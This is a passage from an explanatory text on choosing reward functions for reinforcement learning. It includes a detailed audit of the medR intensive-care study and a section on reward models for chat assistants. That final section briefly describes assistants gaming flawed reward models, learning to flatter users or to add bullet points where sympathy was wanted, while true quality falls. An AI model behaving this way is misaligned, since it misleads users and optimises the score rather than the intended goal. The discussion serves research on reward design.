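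An interval calculated on the same patients used to pick the winner is still somewhat biased in the winner's favor, so the team should treat a narrow win as a tie. It can then choose the reward that clinicians find easier to understand or the policy closer to current practice, since neither criterion depends on the noisy scores.

Reducing the number of comparisons also helps. Averaging a candidate's results over five starting points is better than keeping its best run, because picking the best run is another selection that favors lucky results. Reporting whichever setting or evaluation method gives the most attractive result causes the same problem.

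The clearest estimate of the winner's value comes from the 2,000 patients the team set aside at the start. They played no part in the choice, so the estimate is free of selection bias, although it may still be confounded. The team should name the winner before using these patients, then evaluate only that candidate, once. Evaluating all eight candidates on them and taking the best would just repeat the selection.

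### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A candidate can also win because it suits the algorithm used for the comparison. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted to one learning set-up if another reward does worse in that set-up but better across a wider range of set-ups. They tested this with three discount factors (0.99, 0.8 and 0.5), two learning rates and several algorithms. In every comparison of discount factors or learning rates, some rewards did well in one set-up and badly in another. In their study of 30 experts, 68% overfitted their reward to the algorithm or settings they had chosen.

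The team's written yardstick specifies the algorithm and its settings, so overfitting to them does no harm as long as nobody changes them. If an engineer later lowers the discount factor or switches to a newer algorithm, the team has to repeat the comparison. A sensible precaution is to retrain the two or three leading candidates in one other reasonable set-up and prefer a reward that does well in both.

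Booth and colleagues suggest that searching for the reward and the learning settings together may work better than fixing one before the other. That is reasonable in a simulator, where more trials are easy to run. When only patient records are available, testing eight rewards with ten set-ups means comparing 80 combinations on the same patients, and luck would account for more of the best combination's score than with fewer comparisons.

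### Treating a reward as evidence

A team can keep several reward functions instead of choosing one, and train a policy that does acceptably under all of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers a justification for this. It treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

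*Inverse Reward Design* used a grid called Lavaland as its test. A designer wrote a reward for a robot that had to reach a target while staying on dirt and off grass. The training map contained no lava, so the designer forgot to penalise it, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. A robot that optimised the reward as written might drive through the lava.

The method assigns a probability to each possible set of true weights w, given the written weights w̃:

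P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here φ counts how often the robot meets each type of terrain on the training map when it follows the written reward, and β is the designer's assumed skill. Z(w) adjusts for how well other rewards would have done. The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero and the lava weight doesn't affect the result. Large penalties, small penalties and bonuses for lava all stay as likely as they were before the designer wrote the reward.

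The robot then samples some of these possible rewards and picks the route with the best worst-case result. Some of the sampled rewards penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it. In the simple versions of the task, the robot reliably avoided lava. When two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, it headed for a target that both identified. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three familiar types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

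A pool of programs from a language model gives weaker protection than inverse reward design, which considers every set of weights that fits the evidence, including ones nobody wrote down. The pool includes only the disagreements that happen to appear in its programs. If all eight candidates leave out kidney damage, the worst-case score across them will leave it out too.

### Training against the worst case

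Worst-case training is sensitive to details that don't matter when training on a single reward. In the earlier vasopressor example with the 65 mmHg and 80 mmHg rewards, adding one point an hour to the 80 mmHg reward doesn't change that reward's best policy, but it reverses the worst-case choice.

| Dose | 65 mmHg reward | 80 mmHg reward | Worst case | 80 mmHg reward plus 1 | New worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
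| Low | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve this by measuring every reward relative to a common reference point. They tried three reference points, and the robot's average experience in training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map.

For a hospital, current practice is the natural reference. Suppose clinicians give each dose half the time, so they average 0.75 points an hour under the 65 mmHg reward and 0.25 under the 80 mmHg reward. Compared with current practice, the low dose gains 0.15 under the 65 mmHg reward and loses 0.35 under the 80 mmHg reward. The high dose loses 0.15 under the first and gains 0.35 under the second. Adding a constant to either reward no longer changes these differences. The team also needs to put the rewards on a common scale, since multiplying one by ten would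 let its losses dominate the comparison.

With this reference point, current practice scores zero under both rewards, while always giving the low dose or always giving the high dose scores below zero under at least one. Choosing the policy with the best worst-case score therefore means keeping current practice. This method departs from current practice only when no surviving reward gives the change a negative score.

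The method also has a drawback: any candidate in the pool can block a treatment. One faulty reward that survived screening can therefore rule out a beneficial treatment, and each additional candidate can only make the policy more cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and would steer clear of "a giant pot of gold". In intensive care, the policy could likewise avoid a better treatment because clinicians have rarely tried it.

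The team can take the worst case across the candidate rewards for each hour or for the whole stay. The hourly version is more cautious, because the minimum can come from a different candidate each hour. It is also easier to train with, because the hourly minimum is a reward function that any offline algorithm can use. It worked better in Lavaland too, perhaps because a single sampled reward rarely captured every danger. The hourly minimum is a new candidate, so it needs the same screening and evaluation as the others.

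Averaging the rewards is less cautious. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards that a designer wrote for separate environments, then maximises the expected reward, which is the same as planning with their average. A large gain under one reward can outweigh a loss under another. That is reasonable if the rewards are uncertain guesses at one goal and the possible losses are modest. But if one reward might be detecting a lethal mistake, high scores under the others can outweigh its low score in the average.

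### Asking a person where candidates disagree

A team can also keep several policies and leave the decision to a clinician when their recommendations conflict. For the vasopressor program, five policies might each recommend a dose every hour. The program would show the clinician a recommendation only when the five doses were close, and would otherwise report that it had none.

The number of referrals rises quickly with the number of policies. If each of the five differs from the others in 5% of hours, independently, at least one differs in 23% of hours, or about 16 times in a 72-hour stay. Disagreements probably cluster when patients are sickest and staff have the least time. The team can reduce referrals by ignoring small differences in dose, but it should base the threshold on the clinical effect of a difference, not on how many referrals it wants.

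Asking questions before anyone uses the program is often better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to correcting badly specified rewards. A hospital team could find recorded situations in which the surviving candidates favour different doses and ask clinicians which dose they would give and why. If each question divided the candidates evenly and the answers were always right, three questions would reduce eight candidates to one. Real answers vary, so the team would need to consult several clinicians and ask more questions, though still far fewer questions than if it picked situations at random.

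Neither approach detects a mistake that all the candidates share, such as undertreating the same patients.

### When to reject every candidate

The comparison so far assumes that one of the candidates should be adopted, but keeping current practice is also an option. Suppose all eight policies are exactly as good as the clinicians'. If the estimates are independent, the chance that at least one policy looks better is 99.6%, and the highest estimate will exceed current practice by 1.42 standard errors on average. A team that adopts the top candidate whenever it appears to beat current practice would therefore almost always switch to a policy that is no better.

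The team should therefore write a rejection rule into the yardstick document. It could require that the winner meet every hard minimum and that the 95% confidence interval for its advantage over the clinicians' policy on the reserved patients lie entirely above zero. The team should also reject the whole pool if a deliberately bad reward scores as well as the real candidates, or if the effective sample size is too small to support any comparison.

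A strict rule will also reject some good policies. If a policy is truly 0.05 points better than current practice and the standard error is 0.05, it passes this test about one time in six. Rejecting good policies this often may be acceptable in septic shock, because a bad policy can kill and the results of current care are known. A less strict rule makes sense where current care is poor, where mistakes are mild and reversible, or where the next step is a small supervised trial.

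If the team rejects the pool because the candidates' policies give dangerous doses, it needs a better request or a different template. If the intervals are too wide, it needs more data, because writing more candidates would only add comparisons. In either case, the next attempt needs new reserved patients, because the team has already seen the outcomes of the old ones.

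## Auditing a published case: reward functions for three intensive-care treatments

Xu and colleagues released medR on 3 February 2026. Their system covers most of the procedure described so far, from writing candidates to off-policy evaluation. They published their prompts, their settings and a sample reward program for each treatment, so readers can check much of the work by hand.

### Three treatments and their records

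| | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | MIMIC-IV | eICU | AmsterdamUMCdb |
| Patients | 7,501 | 2,168 | 857 |
| Variables | 46 | 41 | 18 |
| Hourly decision | Fluid and vasopressor, five levels each | Three ventilator settings, 18 combinations | Flow rate, 0–60 mL/kg/h |
| Patients for testing policies | 750 | 217 | 86 |

The sepsis records run from 24 hours before diagnosis to 48 hours after it. The ventilation records cover patients who spent 1 to 14 days on a ventilator, and the dialysis records cover stays of up to 60 days.

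Xu and colleagues split each dataset by patient, using 70% to train policies and 10% each to develop rewards, test policies and test rewards. They trained every policy with an offline method that keeps policies close to the clinicians' decisions, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

### How medR writes its candidates

The language model is first prompted repeatedly to pick the seven most important variables, leaving out those that mainly reflect treatment. Variables that appear in at least 60% of the replies are kept. For sepsis, these were the SOFA score, base excess (a measure of acid balance), lactate, urine output, mean arterial pressure and heart rate.

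The model then writes a program that scores the patient's health Φ at hour t:

Φ(s, t) = δ(t) · Σ w · S(v) · U(Δt)

The sum runs over the chosen variables, and w is each variable's weight. S(v) scores the latest value v from 0 to 1, U(Δt) reduces that score based on the measurement's age in hours, Δt, and δ(t) reduces the total as the stay goes on.

In the sample sepsis program, the score for mean arterial pressure follows a bell curve that peaks at 75 mmHg. The values from the vasopressor example, 67 and 82 mmHg, score 0.91 and 0.93. U falls to 0.37 after six hours without a new measurement. The time factor, δ, halves every 48 hours and is meant to discourage unnecessarily long stays.

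The hourly reward has the fixed form given earlier, the change in health minus a treatment penalty, with a discount factor of 0.99. In the sepsis program, each dose level of either drug adds 0.0625 points an hour to the penalty, so the highest dose of both adds 0.5.

medR sends the same prompt 20 times to get 20 programs.

### The three selection scores

medR runs every candidate over recorded stays and calculates three correlations with its returns:

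- Survival fitness is the correlation with the study's yardstick of survival and stable SOFA scores.
- Confidence fitness is the correlation with the average age of the measurements, with the sign reversed. It favours candidates that give lower returns to stays with old data.
- Competence fitness is the correlation with the efficiency of treatment.

Efficiency for one hour is

E = H(after) − H(now) − 0.1 × dose

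H is the average of the chosen variables' scores on a fixed scale. A variable that should lie in a normal range scores 1 inside it. Outside the normal range, the score depends on the variable's distance from that range divided by its interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its values). The score is 0.5 at a distance of half the interquartile range and 0.007 at a distance of the full interquartile range.

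medR finds the Pareto front of the 20 candidates and picks the one nearest to the ideal point. It uses NSGA-II, an algorithm that normally breeds new candidates over many generations. With a fixed pool, only the algorithm's sorting step has any work to do.

### What the study reports

The table shows each policy's value, estimated by weighted importance sampling. Higher is better. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the scoring reward, which is the same for every value.

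| Source of the training reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' own decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Hand-written, survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Hand-written, clinical measures | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Hand-written, both combined | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| Language model scores each stay | −17.9 | −20.7 | −39.0 |
| One program from GPT-5 | −28.7 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
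| One program from Qwen3-Max | −15.2 | −24.1 | −41.2 |
| medR with GPT-OSS-20B | −12.4 | −18.4 | −39.5 |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Xu and colleagues describe the GPT-4 results as improvements of 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% over clinicians. They also report how often each policy agreed with clinicians' treatment of patients who survived, and medR with GPT-4 agreed most often for sepsis and dialysis doses.

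They tested the parts of the method by removing one at a time and recalculating the selection scores. Each table cell gives survival, confidence and competence fitness, in that order.

| Version | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full medR | 0.68, 0.57, 0.69 | 0.69, 0.82, 0.61 | 0.60, 0.66, 0.60 |
| Without the choice of variables | 0.61, 0.47, 0.55 | 0.65, 0.77, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.46, 0.42 |
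| Without the change in health | 0.44, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.41, 0.24, 0.49 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.48 |
| Without the three-part structure | 0.56, 0.54, 0.56 | 0.60, 0.74, 0.59 | 0.52, 0.70, 0.58 |

The full version scores best in eight of the nine comparisons, which shows that each part helps a reward do well on the selection scores. Because the comparisons involved no new policies, they don't show that any part leads to better treatment.

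### Are the policy values meaningful?

The percentage improvements depend on the zero point of the scoring reward. If the reward subtracted another 100 points from every patient's total, the gap between medR and clinicians in sepsis would still be 42 points, but the improvement would fall from 77% to 27%.

The gap depends on what DeepSeek-R1's reward function rewards. Xu and colleagues don't identify any of the sample programs as DeepSeek-R1's or describe the prompt it received. If the prompt used medR's template, the scoring reward also penalises treatment and would favour medR's policies for that reason. It would have been fairer to estimate every policy's value using the measure the researchers had already defined from survival and SOFA scores.

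Even with this scoring reward, medR clearly beats the best hand-written reward only for ventilation. In sepsis, medR with GPT-4 has a 95% confidence interval of −13.12 to −11.63, which overlaps the hand-written SOFA reward's interval of −14.03 to −12.24. In dialysis, medR leads the survival-only reward by 0.2 points, but medR's interval is 36 points wide. medR with GPT-OSS-20B did worse in dialysis than all three hand-written rewards. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two policies are equally good, but the study doesn't report an interval for the difference.

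Xu and colleagues don't report effective sample sizes either. The widths of their intervals allow a rough estimate. The clinicians' value needs no reweighting, so every test patient counts equally towards it. If returns vary about as much under a learned policy, the effective sample size as a share of the test set is

(width of clinicians' interval / width of policy's interval)²

For medR with GPT-4, this gives 4% (about eight patients) in ventilation and 7% (about six patients) in dialysis. The study of stroke patients described earlier uses 10% as the minimum for importance sampling.

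In sepsis, the same calculation gives 177%, which would require more patients than the test set contains. The patients with most of the weight may be a narrow group with similar returns, or the intervals may measure something other than variation between patients. The policy chose the same combination of drugs as clinicians in only 27.7% of hours. If agreement were independent from hour to hour, the chance of matching a whole 24-hour record would be about 4 in 100 trillion. Agreement does cluster, which makes full matches more likely than that, but the sepsis estimate still probably depends on few patients.

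### Agreement with clinicians

Agreement with clinicians needs no reweighting, so these figures are more reliable, but the differences are mostly small. In sepsis, medR with GPT-4 matched clinicians in 27.70% of survivors' hours, compared with 27.63% for the single program from GPT-5. This gap of 0.07 percentage points is smaller than the standard deviations across seeds, which are 0.41 and 0.87 points respectively.

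The ventilation results depend on which patients are included. Among survivors, medR with GPT-4 matched the clinicians' oxygen setting 56.9% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the best hand-written reward. In the study's other agreement table, which isn't limited to survivors, medR matched the clinicians 51.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the same hand-written reward.

The best evidence of a real difference is for dialysis, where medR with GPT-4 matched 66.4% of survivors' doses and the best hand-written reward matched 56.5%. In the other table, the figures are 66.0% and 60.4%, with standard deviations of about three points. However, closer agreement shows only that a policy is more like current practice, not that it is better.

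### Selection scores that also serve as results

Xu and colleagues present medR's high selection scores as evidence that it works. They argue that this is justified because the scores come from fixed records and aren't used to train the policies. The separate reward test set also supports their case, because a candidate that scored well on the development patients by chance shouldn't do as well on new ones.

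The larger problem is that the scores resemble the template, and testing on new patients doesn't solve it. medR's template specifies programs that discount old measurements and penalize treatment, and its scores then favor low returns on old measurements and high returns on treatment used sparingly. A hand-written reward with no treatment penalty is therefore at a disadvantage. The researchers acknowledge that rewards based on survival have a built-in advantage on survival fitness, but medR has a similar advantage on the other two scores.

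Another weakness of confidence fitness is that a candidate can raise its score by giving higher returns to sicker patients, regardless of how it handles uncertainty. Clinicians test sicker patients more often, so those patients have newer measurements.

The most useful comparison would have been with the other 19 candidates, but the study reports neither their selection scores nor the results of policies trained on them. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether medR's choice was better than a random pick from the pool. Comparing medR with single programs from GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max doesn't settle this, because those models had no template. The GPT-5 sepsis program had higher survival fitness than medR's (0.73 compared with 0.68), yet its policy had a much lower estimated value.

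Limited computing power can't have kept the researchers from training policies on all 20 candidates and checking whether those with better selection scores produced better policies. With five seeds per candidate, this would take 100 short runs. The sepsis policy network has two layers of 32 units and trains for 10 epochs, and the team had eight H200 processors.

They also don't measure how much the candidates differ. They call the pool diverse, but all 20 programs for a treatment come from the same prompt. Even the sample programs for three different treatments all use bell curves and exponential decay, and all reduce the health score as time passes. The programs for a single treatment are probably even more alike.

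### When treatment costs more than recovery can earn

The sepsis program has a more serious problem, which comes from how its rewards add up. As with any potential-based shaping, the health scores in the middle of a stay cancel out. For a stay that ends at hour T, the return is

0.99ᵀ Φ(last) − Φ(first) − discounted treatment costs

Xu and colleagues derive this formula but don't apply it to their own settings. The figures below come from applying it to those settings for two patients who start in the same condition, leaving out treatment costs. "Health" is the score before the time factor is applied.

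| End of stay | Health | Discount | Time factor | Contribution to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 10 | 0.4 | 0.904 | 0.866 | 0.31 |
| Hour 72 | 1.0 | 0.485 | 0.354 | 0.17 |

The reward function gives the patient who is still ill at hour 10 almost twice the reward of the one who has fully recovered by hour 72. Ending at hour 10 with any health score above 0.22 yields a higher reward than full recovery at hour 72.

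This matters only if the policy can affect when a stay ends. The sepsis records stop 48 hours after diagnosis at the latest, so many patients' records have a fixed length. But a patient can die or leave sooner, and ventilation and dialysis can clearly change how long a patient needs them.

The scores also depend on how the program handles the final state. If it set health to zero at death, a patient who died at hour 10 would contribute nothing, and the slow recovery would correctly score higher. But it would have to keep the health score of patients who recover, because setting it to zero for everyone would leave the treatment cost as the only thing a policy could improve. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they handle the last step.

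One of their proofs has this problem because it defines the gain in health as an infinite sum that equals −Φ(first) for every policy. The policy that maximises the full objective is therefore the one with the lowest cost.

Over 72 hours, the sepsis program comes close to the same result. A perfect recovery adds at most 0.17 points. The lowest dose of vasopressor subtracts 0.0625 points an hour, so giving it for the first three hours subtracts 0.19, more than the recovery can add. Giving it for all 72 hours subtracts 3.2 points. The highest-scoring policy for a 72-hour stay is therefore to give almost nothing, even if treatment would save the patient.

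The SOFA score rises with the vasopressor dose, so the program penalises the drug twice, once in the treatment penalty and again in the health score. The prompt's instruction to leave out variables that reflect treatment should have excluded the SOFA score.

The trained policies don't withhold all treatment, probably because the training method keeps them close to clinicians' decisions. Xu and colleagues find that policies trained on hand-written rewards tend to give higher doses than medR's. They take medR's lower doses as a sign of efficiency, but a reward that penalizes treatment too heavily would also lower doses.

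The treatment penalty may also explain medR's high survival fitness. A patient who gets the middle dose of both drugs for 72 hours loses 18 points before discounting, while the health terms total between −1.5 and 1. The program therefore ranks patients mainly by how little treatment they received. Because of confounding by severity, this ranking would correlate with survival even if the health score were useless. It could also explain why the study's charts show mortality falling as the reward rises. The researchers could test this by calculating survival fitness for the treatment penalty alone.

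### Reading the sample programs

A program can pass every automatic check and still define health incorrectly. For two of the sample programs, the table compares the highest-scoring values with normal values.

| Program | Variable | Highest-scoring value | Normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis | Creatinine | 433 µmol/L | about 53–106 |
| Dialysis | Potassium | 5.2 mmol/L | 3.5–5.0 |
| Ventilation | Carbon dioxide in the blood | 17 mmHg | 35–45 |

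The dialysis program takes every variable as input on a scale from 0, the lowest recorded value, to 1, the highest. A comment in the code gives the median creatinine as 0.211 and the range as 0.024 to 1.97, which is consistent with millimoles per litre. The model used 0.21 as the target without converting it to the program's scale. On that scale the median is about 0.10, so a target of 0.21 corresponds to a creatinine level roughly twice the median.

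As a result, a patient with a normal creatinine of 90 µmol/L scores 0.002 on this variable, and one at 433 scores 1. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so the program can penalise dialysis when it works as intended. Because of another scale error, the worst possible SOFA score still earns 0.91 out of 1.

The ventilation program rewards lower carbon dioxide even below the normal range given in its comments. Ventilating a patient too hard lowers carbon dioxide, and very low levels reduce blood flow to the brain. The program's treatment penalty probably prevents the most extreme over-ventilation. Going from 40 to 25 mmHg adds 0.04 points once, while raising the volume of each breath by one level subtracts 0.06 points every hour.

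A clinician who saw these targets in ordinary units would spot the mistakes quickly. Xu and colleagues had clinicians check the choice of variables but don't mention a clinical review of the programs.

The programs also wouldn't run as printed. The sepsis program uses the variable `competence_component` without defining it, and the dialysis program does the same with `base_potential`. The ventilation program calls a function, `normalize`, that is missing from the listing. The researchers must have trained on working code, so these may only be copying errors, but readers can't tell what the working versions calculated.

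The comments in the sepsis program are harder to explain. They attribute its settings to "Champion 2", "Champion 3" and a "Knee Point Champion", as if the model had merged the winners of an earlier round. The published pseudocode has one round of 20 programs and no merging, but elsewhere the paper mentions an iterative refinement process without describing it. If there was a second round, the researchers compared more than 20 candidates, and the model had access to earlier scores when it wrote the final program. The comparison with single attempts by GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max would then be even less equal.

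### Which problems are serious

Several mistakes look like slips in preparing the paper:

- The dialysis agreement figures for Qwen3-Max and for medR with GPT-OSS-20B are identical, including the standard deviations.
- The text gives survival fitness in dialysis without the choice of variables as 0.40, but the table has 0.50.
- The sepsis data come from MIMIC-IV in the main text and MIMIC-III in the appendix.
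- The single-program comparison uses GPT-5 in one table of agreement and GPT-4 in the other.
- The dialysis dose is continuous in the main text and binary in the appendix, and has four levels in the sample program.

Correcting these would probably leave the main conclusions unchanged, although the description of the dialysis dose affects how anyone would calculate importance weights.

The yardstick's formula gives credit only for hours in which the SOFA score is less than two points above or below its level at admission. Suppose a patient starts with a SOFA score of 10, improves to 8 after 12 hours, stays there and survives. Over 72 hours, this patient gets 1.17 on the yardstick, while a survivor whose SOFA score stays at 10 gets 2. The formula may be a misprint, since the paper's text describes the measure as an increase in SOFA and the code may count only increases. If the code matches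 the formula, the study chose its rewards partly for favouring patients who failed to improve.

The flaws in the method are more serious because better proofreading wouldn't fix them. The study doesn't disclose the scoring reward or report effective sample sizes, reuses selection scores as results, and makes no comparison with the other 19 candidates. It also uses a penalty for treatment that outweighs the reward for recovery. The study shows that language models can write reward functions that score well on these three measures, but it gives little reason to believe that the chosen functions would lead to better care.

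Some of the study's decisions are worth copying. It splits the data by patient, with separate patients for developing rewards and for testing policies. It accounts for the age of measurements, which many hand-written rewards ignore, and covers three treatments in three databases. Xu and colleagues also call for prospective validation and human oversight before any clinical use. Publishing the programs made most of this audit possible. *Reward the Reward Designer*, by Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, argues that researchers should benchmark and publish reward designs as contributions in their own right. The creatinine target is an example of how outside readers can help.

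### A checklist for other studies

A reviewer can put these questions to any study that chooses reward functions from records:

1. What measure compares the policies, who wrote it, and can readers see it? Ignore percentage gains if the scale has no natural zero.
2. Did the researchers split the records by patient, and did they report final results on patients who played no part in any choice?
3. How many candidates did they write in total, counting earlier rounds, repairs and merged programs?
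4. How many of those candidates lead to different policies?
5. How well do policies trained on the rejected candidates do? At a minimum, compare the winner with a random pick from the pool.
6. Did the competing methods get the same template, the same number of attempts and the same tuning?
7. What is the effective sample size for each estimate? If it is missing, compare the interval's width with the width for the clinicians' own policy.
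8. Is there a confidence interval for the difference between the winner and the best simple alternative?
9. What is the most that a full recovery can earn over a typical stay, and how many hours of treatment cost the same amount?
10. What return would the reward give to an early death, a slow recovery and a stay with no treatment?
11. Does the treatment cost alone pass the selection test? If it does, the test may be measuring how ill patients were.
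12. Does the published program run, and has a clinician checked its targets in ordinary units?
13. Do the claims in the text hold in every table, including those for the smallest group of patients?

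## Applying the procedure to chat assistants and recommendation services

Some steps are easier when the people at risk use a chat assistant or a recommendation service. A company can train an assistant on a candidate reward, have it answer stored questions, and pay raters to compare the answers before any user sees one, so it doesn't need off-policy evaluation to judge single answers. But raters can't show how months of use affect people, and training an assistant on every candidate is expensive, so developers still do much of the choosing offline.

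### Where a pool of reward models comes from

For a chat assistant, the candidates are usually reward models, neural networks that give one score to a whole answer. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and train the network to score the preferred answer higher. The training formula is the same one that Tan and colleagues applied to pairs of hospital stays. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores, often with a penalty for behaving very differently from how it did before this training.

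Developers can produce a pool of reward models by changing the random seed, the comparisons, the training settings, or the starting language model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried all four in *RewardBench 2*. One set of comparisons helped most with safety and staying on topic, another helped with factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average. In mathematics the starting model mattered most, and reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat those built on Llama models ten times as large.

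Some developers instead ask a language model to compare two answers and explain its verdict. Candidate reward functions can then differ in the instructions or rubric given to this judge. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested judges with the set-ups of two existing benchmarks. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training described above.) Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer 68% of the time with one set-up and 59% with the other.

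### Does accuracy predict a good assistant?

The usual offline test is accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. RewardBench 2 makes this test harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores about 25%. Several studies have checked whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the assistant trained with it.

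Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They also trained assistants with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the preferences in the training data. They treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as candidates, which gave 90 pairs.

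Frick and colleagues had nine reward models label training data for the same assistant, then trained it using DPO, a method that works directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing anonymous assistants, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting versions.

Three studies from 2026 are less encouraging. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues studied judges that explain their verdicts. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model to simulate true quality. *Personalized RewardBench* tested how well reward models fit individual users' preferences.

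| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation of accuracy with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-n | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Rough signal, then a plateau |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 (rank) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 (rank) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
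| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative (rank) |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Probably 6 | Best-of-n | 0.26 (rank) |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Probably 6 | PPO | 0.37 (rank) |

Many of these correlations are imprecise. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics and highlighted the best, so some of that metric's lead may be due to selection bias. The values for *Personalized RewardBench* are consistent with a ranking of six models, and with so few models, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

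Accuracy is also better at separating candidates that differ widely in quality. Reversing preferences produces some clearly bad reward models, which accuracy can detect. The judges that Lai and colleagues compared all scored between 73% and 76% on one benchmark, so accuracy could hardly separate them. A developer choosing among good reward models will usually find their scores similarly close.

The choice of reward model still affects users. In the Chatbot Arena vote, the best of the nine trained assistants scored 1216 and the original assistant scored 1178, so voters should prefer the best one to the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, including the one trained with the largest reward model. The reward models' scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the votes. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories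 predicted the votes slightly better (a correlation of 0.80) than its average accuracy did, perhaps because an assistant learns during training to exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

Malik and colleagues found that PPO results stopped improving once a reward model was reasonably good. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good assistants. But results fell sharply when the reward model and the assistant started from different versions of a language model, even when the reward model had a top score. For example, reward models built on Llama Instruct did poorly at training a Tulu assistant, although both descend from the same Llama base model. The researchers advise developers to copy the recipe for a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own starting model instead of using the finished reward model.

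### How a more accurate model can train a worse assistant

In best-of-n sampling, the reward model only ranks answers the assistant has already written, so a perfectly accurate one is always the best choice. Training the assistant also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the assistant is likely to write, however accurately it ranks them.

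In a simplified assistant that stores a separate number for each answer, training raises the number for answer y at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the probability that the assistant gives answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and V is the average reward of the assistant's answers. Suppose the assistant gives one of three answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Model 1's score | Model 2's score |
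|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |

Model 1 ranks every pair correctly, while Model 2 puts B above C. Yet average quality at first rises about 83 times as fast under Model 2, because its scores clearly separate A from the other two. With unlimited training, the assistant would end up giving C under Model 1 and B under Model 2, but developers usually train for only a short time. Multiplying Model 1's scores by 50 would fix the slow improvement here. The problem is harder to notice when a reward model spreads its scores widely over bad answers that the assistant never writes, because the overall scale then looks normal.

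Razin and colleagues tested this with five ordinary reward models and one they built to rank answers perfectly but with small gaps between scores. The perfect ranker improved the assistant much more slowly than less accurate models did. The variance of the scores on the assistant's own answers had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the data. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, while an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. The perfect ranker's deliberately small gaps account for some of this pattern, and true quality came from a simulated measure. With longer training, the less accurate models stopped helping sooner, and quality could fall.

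Where a reward model makes its mistakes also matters. Wen and colleagues calculated that if a reward model with 75% accuracy gave scores equal to true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, half of any gain in score would be a gain in true quality. In their experiments, true quality hardly fell with some reward models as optimisation continued, but fell noticeably with others of similar accuracy.

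Systematic mistakes can explain such differences. Suppose one reward model gets 85% of comparisons right and makes its mistakes at random. Another gets 95% right, but nearly all its mistakes favour answers that flatter the user. An assistant trained with the second model can raise its score by flattering users more and more, until the behaviour behind those rare mistakes becomes usual for the assistant.

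Lai and colleagues trained assistants with two judges whose scores differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. The assistant trained with the first judge kept improving, while the one trained with the second got much worse even as its reward rose. On one benchmark, the second judge gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the first. For example, a judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic answer, but because it has bullet points. An assistant trained with that judge could learn to write more bullet points instead of showing more sympathy.

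When Lai and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound, the correlation with the trained assistants' performance rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. This result comes from about seven judges, two of which the team had trained to give sound reasons. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and marked the judges against them. The measure is promising, but other researchers need to test it on judges that were not trained for it.

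Some scoring mistakes do little harm, and some can even help. Shang and colleagues show that scoring a below-average answer too low usually changes little, because training moves away from that answer anyway. In one simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was much more likely at the start, training settled on it and stalled. Wrongly scoring it −1 made the assistant learn the best answer directly.

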